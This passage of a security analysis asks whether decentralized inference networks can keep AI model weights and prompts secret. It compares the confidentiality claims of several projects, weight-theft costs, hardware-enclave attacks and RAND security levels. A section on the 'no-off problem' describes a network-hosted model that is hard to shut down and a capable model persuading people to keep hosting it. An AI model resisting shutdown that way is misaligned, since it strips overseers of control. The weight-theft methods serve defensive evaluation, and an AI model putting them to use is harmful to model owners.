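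Inference Labs' documentation shows little sign of the other technologies it advertises. The *FAQ* names two supported systems, JSTprove and Circom, which both produce proofs but don't encrypt the computation. The glossary calls homomorphic encryption a "complementary" technology. Another version of the homepage also advertises trusted hardware, but the published requirements for miners are an ordinary eight-core processor, 32 gigabytes of memory, a fast connection and a terabyte of storage.

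Inference Labs' *Verified AI for Bittensor* says the company built the subnet partly to "democratize model confidentiality". This broad claim may be accurate in a narrow sense. The project's README, *Subnet 2*, says miners use "custom" models and earn rewards for making efficient ones. A miner who owns a model can prove its answers to the network without handing over the weights. This doesn't help an owner who wants to keep a model secret while running it on someone else's machine.

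### Whole models on one machine

Some Bittensor subnets don't split models. On Constantinople, each miner runs the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, so an attacker would need only one machine and one assignment to get the weights. Qwen2.5-7B is an open-weight model, so anyone can already download its weights.

Constantinople checks that miners run the correct model, but the check gives users no privacy. A validator asks a miner for the hidden states at random layers and positions in the text, then compares them with its own calculation. A miner running a smaller model would return the wrong numbers. The project also offers "all inference data" for download. Taken literally, that includes users' prompts, so it is risky to send anything confidential through Constantinople without knowing what the dataset contains.

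engy, subnet 53, is a good example of a limited claim in clear language. It serves open-weight models on miners' consumer graphics cards and promises that "the model you pay for is the model that ran". The project publishes a hash for each set of weights, which anyone can recompute from the public files. Every answer comes with a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, and the project is introducing audits in which someone recalculates selected matrix multiplications. The README says outright that there is no trusted hardware: "The proof pins the math, not the machine."

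That promise suits public models but would be hard to extend to proprietary ones, because auditors need the weights to repeat the calculations and outsiders need them to recompute the hash. The owner could do all the auditing, but users would then have to trust the owner, and the miners would still have the weights.

### Claims that rest on trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is the only mechanism here that could, if it works, keep both weights and prompts from the machine's owner. A claim about it still needs to specify who is prevented from seeing what. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. These are often three different parties, and in a decentralized network the service provider is a stranger.

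0G Labs, for example, tells GLM-5 users specifically who can't read their prompts, but this promise covers no other data. To protect secret weights too, a network would have to deliver them encrypted and release the key only to a machine that had proved it was running the approved software.

A buyer should also check that the network requires trusted hardware on every machine that handles readable data. If trusted hardware is optional, the network may still send a request to a machine without it.

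### A protocol draft that promises no secrecy

The most candid document is a proposal for a common standard, *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It describes ODSI, a framework in which untrusted participants each run some of a model's layers. The proposal covers the architecture but leaves the message formats to later documents, so nobody can deploy it as it stands. The draft was due to expire on 3 September 2026, because such drafts lapse six months after publication unless someone renews or replaces them.

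Wang and colleagues state that ODSI by default gives prompts and hidden states no confidentiality "beyond transport-level protection", which covers the connection between two machines but not the data on either of them. They acknowledge that spreading the work over many participants may let more of them see parts of it. They leave trusted hardware and encrypted computation as possible additions.

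The introduction is more optimistic about privacy. Wang and colleagues present the privacy risk of sending prompts to central data centres as a reason to decentralize. Running a model closer to the user can reduce that risk if the user knows and trusts the nearby machine, but ODSI lets anyone join, so the machine may belong to a stranger.

ODSI's privacy section doesn't discuss keeping weights secret, and the framework's main safeguards wouldn't protect them. Participants put down a deposit, which they lose for wrong answers, missed deadlines or broken commitments, but not for copying a layer. ODSI also has several machines repeat important steps and compare the results, which exposes the same layers to more operators. Its privacy claims still match its design, because Wang and colleagues never claim that it keeps weights secret.

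### Claims and designs side by side

| Project and claim | Concerns | Mechanism | What a node can read | What is running | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues: one honest server prevents reconstruction of the model | Weights | Layer splitting, with the first and last layers on the owner's client | All weights of its layers | Experiments | False with several servers per part, though the client's first layer does help |
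| Shrestha and colleagues: prompts stay private | Prompts | The client turns text into hidden states | Hidden states | Experiments | False for public models, plausible but unproven for secret ones |
| Inference Labs: guaranteed confidentiality | Weights and data | Zero-knowledge proofs, with homomorphic encryption advertised | Inputs or activations, and the weights of its slice | A live proof network, with no documented use of homomorphic encryption | False for miners, true for what verifiers learn from a zero-knowledge proof |
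| Inference Labs: an owner can prove which model ran | Correctness, and weights against auditors | Zero-knowledge proof by the owner | No outside node needs the weights | Software tested on small image models | Holds |
| Constantinople: miners run the real model | Correctness | Spot checks of hidden states | The whole model and the prompts | A subnet serving a public model | Reasonable, and no protection for prompts |
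| engy: the model paid for is the one that ran | Correctness | Published hashes and activation fingerprints, with audits to follow | Readable public weights and the data it processes | A subnet serving public models | Suitably narrow |
| Wang and colleagues: no confidentiality by default | Prompts and hidden states | Encrypted connections only | Its layers and their hidden states | A draft framework | Accurate |

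Privacy claims most often fall short by not saying who the information is hidden from. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights from the person who checks the proof, but this is advertised simply as "private". The privacy claims of Nesa and c0mpute have similar gaps.

Some summaries also omit conditions that the full document states. Shrestha and colleagues list three: protecting prompts requires that the servers lack the embedding model, protecting weights requires an honest server, and getting correct answers requires an honest majority. Their abstract omits only the first. It also says that a single honest node maintains "security", which a reader could easily take to include protecting prompts.

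Projects rarely mention that checking for cheating gives more people access to weights and hidden states. The owner of a secret model would have to do these checks itself or trust the people doing them not to steal the model.

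## Could such a network safely host a leading laboratory's secret weights?

No design available in 2026 could safely host a leading laboratory's secret weights on machines run by strangers. Readable shards are too easy to collect, computing with secret-shared weights is too slow, and trusted hardware gives little protection against an attacker who owns the machine. Shards that change over time might deter individuals, but a rival company or a state could afford to retrain a stolen copy. A network of known operators under contract is more likely to be safe, though it would lack some of the protections of a single guarded site.

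### What the owner would need

The owner has to keep out well-funded criminals and foreign intelligence services until the weights lose their value, for example because free models have caught up. That may take months or years, and a thief can keep copied shards all that time while waiting for a better way to combine them. The service also has to be fast enough for paying customers.

The usual standard for securing model weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation's report that draws on interviews with 32 experts. The report defines five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

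| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stay inside the organisation |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central, restricted management of stored weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
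| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |

A network that gives readable weights to strangers fails the SL1 measure in the table. RAND doesn't treat its lists as compliance rules, so a different design could still qualify if it stopped the same attackers. But RAND's general advice is to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, and some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Weights, unlike research ideas, can be centralised on secured servers, as a later RAND report points out, but a network of strangers gives up that advantage.

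SL5 would be an unfair test because nobody can meet it while serving customers. In 2024, RAND considered it "currently not possible" and judged that no one could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. They plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, so they would keep each system with direct access to the weights inside a single building.

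The laboratories themselves have committed to lower levels of security. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required that certain models be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights. The company's first policy also included a promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. Google DeepMind now applies "Security Level 2+" to models with misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

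Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. No laboratory has confirmed this. A reasonable minimum for a network is therefore to stop criminals and insiders. A leading model will eventually also face states, which are harder to stop.

### Readable shards and secret shares

Plain layer splitting doesn't stop even a lone professional, who could collect every shard without breaking into anything. Under the earlier assumptions, that would cost roughly $16,000 for a model with 70 billion weights. For one 20 times larger, with 1.4 trillion weights, it would cost only about $39,000 at $2 per hour for each machine. This assumes the larger model is split into 40 stages of 70 gigabytes, with five replicas of each, and that the network fills those 200 places daily from a pool of 1,000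 machines. An attacker with ten of those machines would have an even chance of a complete set after 81 days.

Secret sharing offers much stronger protection, but it is slow. A 70-billion-weight model on three servers is projected to take 27 minutes per token, so a 200-token reply would take almost four days. The owner would also have to trust that nobody could gain access to two of the three servers. An intelligence agency could try bribery and extortion, both of which RAND lists among the ways to steal weights.

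### Trusted hardware in a stranger's home

Trusted hardware is fast enough. In a typical design, the owner would send a shard to an operator as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the shard and sends it to the operator's machine.
2. The machine's processor signs an attestation, a report of which software is running in its protected memory.
3. The owner checks the report and releases the decryption key.
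4. The software decrypts the shard inside the protected memory, where the operator shouldn't be able to read it.

Researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly broken this protection. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack recorded memory traffic on Intel and AMD servers and extracted secret keys, in some cases including keys used to sign attestations. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board, built with $159 of parts, that drops chosen writes to memory so that the processor keeps using old data. On servers with Intel's TDX protection, the researchers used it to read a protected virtual machine's memory and to make a machine with a backdoor pass attestation. The board can also interfere with AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

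The forged attestation is the worst of these results for a model's owner, because the owner would check the report in step 2, find nothing wrong and send the key to the thief. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a rogue technician or contractor at a data centre could install the board in one brief visit. In a network of strangers, the attacker owns the server and can take as long as they like.

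Graphics cards with built-in protection don't solve this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell cards depends on the main processor's trusted environment, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers therefore don't promise protection against an owner who physically tampers with the machine.

*Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack that lets whoever controls an AMD server read a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. Manufacturers can often patch such flaws. A problem that is harder to fix is that attestation shows what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented an attacker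 from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

If a model's layers were split across machines with trusted hardware, a thief would have to defeat the protection on each machine. But the same method should work on every machine of the same type, and ten boards cost $1,590. Trusted hardware is more useful inside a guarded building, where a thief has to get in first. RAND includes it at SL4, alongside guards, access controls and monitoring, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for laboratories.

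### Changing shards and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations

The changing shards that Long and colleagues designed are fast enough too, so the question is how much a theft would cost. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. In the test on a small model, retraining a mismatched copy took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train a new one. If the figure were exactly 60 percent for a Claude model, the cost would be:

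- 0.6 × 10²⁶ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations at most
- about 42 million hours on a card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second
- about $83 million at $2 per hour.

A cost of $83 million would deter individuals and most criminal groups. But it is a twelfth of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume for a state, and a rival laboratory could easily afford it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $83 million a day.

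A rich rival might still prefer to train its own model for $139 million, if it knew how. Long and colleagues assume it would know how, because their networks publish the code and training data, but a laboratory keeps both secret. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A competitor might therefore need far more than 10²⁶ operations to match a Claude model on its own, which would make the stolen layers more valuable than the ratio suggests.

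The 60 percent figure comes from a model with about a billion weights, and it isn't clear whether it would rise or fall for a larger one. The share rose to about 80 percent when the team set a harder target, so matching a leading model might take even more. But a larger model would have proportionally less to repair, because the matrices needed to reconnect the shards shrink relative to the model. They equalled about 5 percent of the small model's weights, whereas the nine needed for a ten-way split of Llama 3 70B would equal 0.9 percent.

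If a thief could calculate those matrices from two copies of a stage, they wouldn't need to retrain. The cost would fall to around $1.4 million, based on the ratio of about 0.01 estimated earlier for that shortcut, and a criminal syndicate could pay that. Whether the shortcut works is untested, and it matters more than the exact percentage.

The example also leaves out later training. The retraining test measured how well the copy predicted web text, and Kaplan explains that this kind of score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave helpfully. A thief who repaired the model with web text might have to repeat that stage, or train on answers bought from the real model. Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure does include later training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum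 thread. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more.

All of this also assumes, as Long and colleagues do, that the attacker is small. A state or a rival laboratory could break that assumption by connecting a data centre. Long noted in 2024 that large centralised clusters can join decentralised networks.

### What speaks for a network

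To steal a model from a network, a thief has to get many pieces, whereas at a laboratory one corrupt administrator or one burglary might be enough. But a laboratory that trained its model centrally already has a complete copy, and putting shards on other people's machines doesn't remove it. Only a model trained in pieces from the start, with no complete backup, can't be stolen whole from one place.

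Networks could also mobilise a lot of hardware. Long compares the 350,000 data-centre cards that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, with Bitcoin mining, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022. Volunteers alone have never come close to that, so Long concludes that contributors must be paid. Bitcoin mining shows how much equipment people will buy for a reward, but mining machines can't run language models. Laboratories' own clusters have also grown a great deal since.

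Under Long's proposal, Protocol Learning, small countries and companies could earn a share of a leading model, and a say in its design, without building a data centre. This is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it supports collectively owned models more than it supports a laboratory sending its existing weights to strangers.

For many models, partial secrecy is enough. A company whose fine-tuned model gives it a six-month advantage may only need theft to be more trouble than buying access. A group of universities might accept a scheme that stops casual copying, because its members have reputations to lose. Long also argues that an unextractable model is harder to misuse, since nobody can take a private copy and train away its safeguards. Even imperfect protection would prevent some of that misuse. But partial secrecy isn't enough for a model whose theft could do serious harm,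 because a single thief could cause that harm.

### The no-off problem

If a network kept its weights from everyone, stopping the model could be difficult. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but Long warns that a model on a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw at nearly the same time, although they earn money by staying, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income. A capable model might persuade people to keep contributing machines. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning.

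He describes one possible way to stop a dangerous training run. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and relies on deposits to discourage cheating, outsiders could spend heavily to join the run and ruin it with false updates. If the network could check contributions almost perfectly with little extra computation, this would no longer work, and physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. False updates can only do damage during training, because a finished model no longer accepts them. Anyone rich enough could also use this method to wreck a harmless run.

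Long still argues that the overall risk would be lower than today. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden or poisoned behaviour. Shared ownership would keep a few companies from controlling what everyone's AI treats as true. Laboratories would have less reason to race, because pooling their computers would give better results than competing.

But public training data don't replace access to the model. Thiergart and colleagues say that research into a model's internal workings needs direct access to the weights. In an unextractable network, safety researchers could do this work only if the participants agreed to run it for them, piece by piece.

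The argument about racing is also weak. It relies on pooled computing being clearly better, and rival networks could race one another as companies do. Long concedes that participants with more computing power would have more influence. The concentration of stake on Bittensor suggests this could leave a small group in charge.

Long may overstate the danger in one respect. A layer-split model needs every stage, so it stops if all the replicas of any one stage disappear. With 20 stages and five replicas of each, switching off five of the 100 machines could stop it. If nobody had a backup of that stage, the network would have to train a replacement. Authorities would need to find all five machines holding the same stage before others copied their weights, which is hard if the network hides who holds what. Adding replicas would make the model harder to stop but also easier to steal.

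An owner can avoid the no-off problem by running one essential stage on its own machines. Pluralis did this in its 2026 training run by running the first and last stages itself. A laboratory that used a network to serve its secret model would probably do the same, because the early layers are the hardest to replace. The laboratory could then switch the service off, but the network would again depend on a central owner. The no-off problem therefore applies mainly to models that nobody owns outright. If thieves collected the weights anyway, switching off the network wouldn't stop their copies.

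### Contracted operators and open networks

A contract lets the owner require background checks, guards, inspections and approved hardware, and sue an operator who breaks the terms. An operator who wants to attach a $159 board to a server then has to avoid being caught by colleagues or cameras. The false identities that make it easy to collect shards in an open network are also much harder to create when the owner visits each site.

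Splitting a model between contracted firms can add protection if their weaknesses are independent. Suppose each of ten firms has a 10 percent chance of losing its shard to a thief while the model is valuable. If one firm held the whole model, the chance of losing it would be 10 percent, but the chance of a thief getting all ten shards would be one in 10 billion. The real risk would be higher, because a thief can do without some late layers. If all ten firms run the same software, one unknown flaw might expose every shard, and the risk would be back near 10 percent. The owner would have to prove that the firms differ in their software, staff and suppliers, and that no government could force several of them to hand over their shards.

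Splitting a model across sites also weakens one of the best defences against theft, a physical limit on how much data can leave. Suppose Llama 3 70B were secret and served 1,000 conversations at once, each at 30 tokens per second. A single site hosting the whole model would send out only text, at about 120 kilobytes per second. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, a thief using the entire capacity would need two weeks to copy out the 141 gigabytes of weights. In a ten-way split, each site has to send about 490 megabytes of hidden states per second to the next. That connection could carry the site's 13.7-gigabyte shard out in half a minute. A careful thief who used only 1 percent of the capacity would need almost four years at the single site, but 47 minutes at each of the ten.

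Contracted operators would therefore have to prove that ten connected sites are safer than the best one of them alone. They could plausibly make that case to an owner who doesn't trust any single firm or can't find one with enough capacity, but they would find it hard to convince a laboratory with its own secure data centre.

A permissionless network would need much more evidence of safety, because there is no way to show who its operators are. The evidence would have to show that even if one wealthy party controls a large share of the machines, has opened them up, and is also a customer, its cheapest attack would cost more than the model is worth. This would have to hold for a model of realistic size and for as long as the weights matter. The evidence would also have to show that nobody can use a software update to send every shard to themselves, and no open network has published evidence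 that meets these requirements.
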